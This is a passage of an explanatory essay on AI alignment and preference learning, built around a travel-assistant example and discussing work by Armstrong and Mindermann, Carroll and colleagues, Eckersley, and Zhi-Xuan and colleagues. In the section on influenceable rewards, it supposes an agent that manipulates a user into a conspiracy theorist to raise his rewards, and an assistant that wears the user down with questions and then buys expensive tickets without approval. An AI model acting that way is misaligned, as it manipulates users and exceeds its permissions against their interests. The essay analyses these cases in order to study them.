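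The simplest solution for a travel assistant is to show the user the conflict and ask which preference to give up. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people often resolved such conflicts by changing their choices.

### Which choices are mistakes?

Suppose a user keeps booking 6 a.m. flights and missing them. They may want to travel early but struggle to get up, or they may prefer to sleep in and be bad at choosing flights. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't settle questions like this from behaviour alone, even if we know what someone would do in every situation.

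They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. Many pairs produce the same policy:

- a rational planner, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else (this is Shah's function again)
- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this policy, and a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that always takes the worst action, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

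We can also take any sensible explanation of a person's behavior, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner pursue the opposite of its reward. Under this new explanation, the person behaves the same way but wants the reverse of what we thought and consistently fails to get it.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the three pairs in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, and these three add very little to that, so they are among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

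A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, so it is probably more complex than the three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it.

They conclude that a developer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. They don't consider the task hopeless, because people often agree about one another's mistakes and so must share some of these assumptions.

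In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This assumption would explain why someone uses a shortcut that sometimes fails, and would count against the theory that they consistently pursue the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought they would be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

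Armstrong's later proposal avoids the theorem by using people's mental models as well as their behaviour. He acknowledges that treating part of a mental model as a preference is still a normative assumption. Believing a user who says "I wish I'd booked a later flight" is also a normative assumption, but a reasonable one for a travel assistant to make.

### When the agent can change the user's mind

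A user's preferences can be consistent at every moment and still change over time in ways that conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where an agent can cause the change.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first one a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one a reward of 100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 0. An agent that adds up Bob's evaluations at each step will therefore convert him.

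Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluations should count:

| Whose evaluations count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | The agent may make him easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | His objections before he changed don't count |
| Bob's at the start | The agent may stop him from changing his mind for good reasons |
| Those Bob would have had without the agent | The agent can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him |
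| Bob's at each step, if the agent doesn't affect how he changes | The agent may be able to do very little |
| Bob's at the current step only | Some manipulation, such as clickbait, works immediately |
| Those of one version of Bob, chosen by the developer | The developer has to justify the choice |
| Those of every possible version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the agent did nothing | The agent may have to do nothing |

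All of these can be written as utility functions over histories, but looking at the numbers doesn't show which one to choose. If the agent were introducing Bob to exercise, the rewards could be the same, but many people would approve of the change.

The travel assistant could cause a similar change by asking so many trivial questions that the user tells it to stop. It could then buy expensive plane tickets without approval, and the user wouldn't object. The user's original preferences might rank this history very low. But if we always follow those preferences, the user can never decide they were wrong to want so many questions.

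### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. The system could leave some options unranked or assign probabilities to several rankings. He mainly discusses decisions that affect whole populations, where plausible principles about happiness, equality and population size together produce a cycle in the ranking.

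Eckersley proves that we have to leave at least two comparisons open in any cycle of preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and we leave only the comparison between C and A open. A is still better than B, and B better than C, so transitivity requires A to be better than C. We can therefore keep only one of the person's three preferences, and we have to decide which.

Assigning probabilities to rankings can preserve more information than the Bradley–Terry model does. For the person who switched between three rankings, giving each ranking a probability of 1/3 reproduces exactly the two-in-three odds that the model missed. These probabilities still don't determine which option the agent should take.

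Eckersley lists several things an agent could do when it can't rank its options, such as asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, or doing nothing. He considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing can be the worst choice if a booking deadline is about to pass. An agent that uses a set of utility functions to represent a user with preferential gaps faces the same problem.

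### Standards for the agent's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences can change or conflict between contexts. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. An assistant with a wider role should meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

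The standards might require a travel assistant to get approval for large purchases, disclose commissions and never wear users down with pointless questions. The last requirement would stop the assistant from changing the user's mind in the way just described, without the developer having to decide whether the user's original or changed preferences are right.

A standard can fit an individual poorly, though. A rule requiring the assistant to get approval for every ticket would give the travel user TA instead of TN. Standards can also conflict, and somebody has to decide who negotiates them.

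A good travel agent tries to book what the client wants, so standards for the agent's conduct don't make preferences irrelevant. If the client's preferences form a cycle, the agent still needs a way to choose. A standard can require the agent to explain the conflict and ask the client what to do, but it doesn't determine which ticket is best for this client.

### Utility functions as idealisations

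A developer can accept these criticisms and still use a utility function as an idealisation, much as an engineer might ignore friction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that treating people as maximisers has been very successful in economics. A single function also makes trade-offs explicit. If the travel assistant's function values an hour of the user's time at £5, the user can see that and correct it.

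The errors may not matter much either. As Ford and colleagues noted, people's cycles mostly involve options of nearly equal value. If A, B and C are three similar hotels, giving them the same reward is a reasonable approximation, and the user loses little whichever one the assistant books.

This defence is weaker when an agent searches through many options for the highest score. If an assistant scores 10,000 itineraries with a slightly inaccurate function, the top-scoring one will often be one whose score is too high. The defence is also weaker when the function leaves out something the user cares about, such as whether the assistant asks before it pays.

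The developer can test the idealisation by fitting the function to some of the user's answers and checking which of the others it gets wrong. Predicting even odds when the user chooses one option two times in three is a small error if the options are similar hotels, but it matters more if one is an expensive ticket that the user can't cancel.
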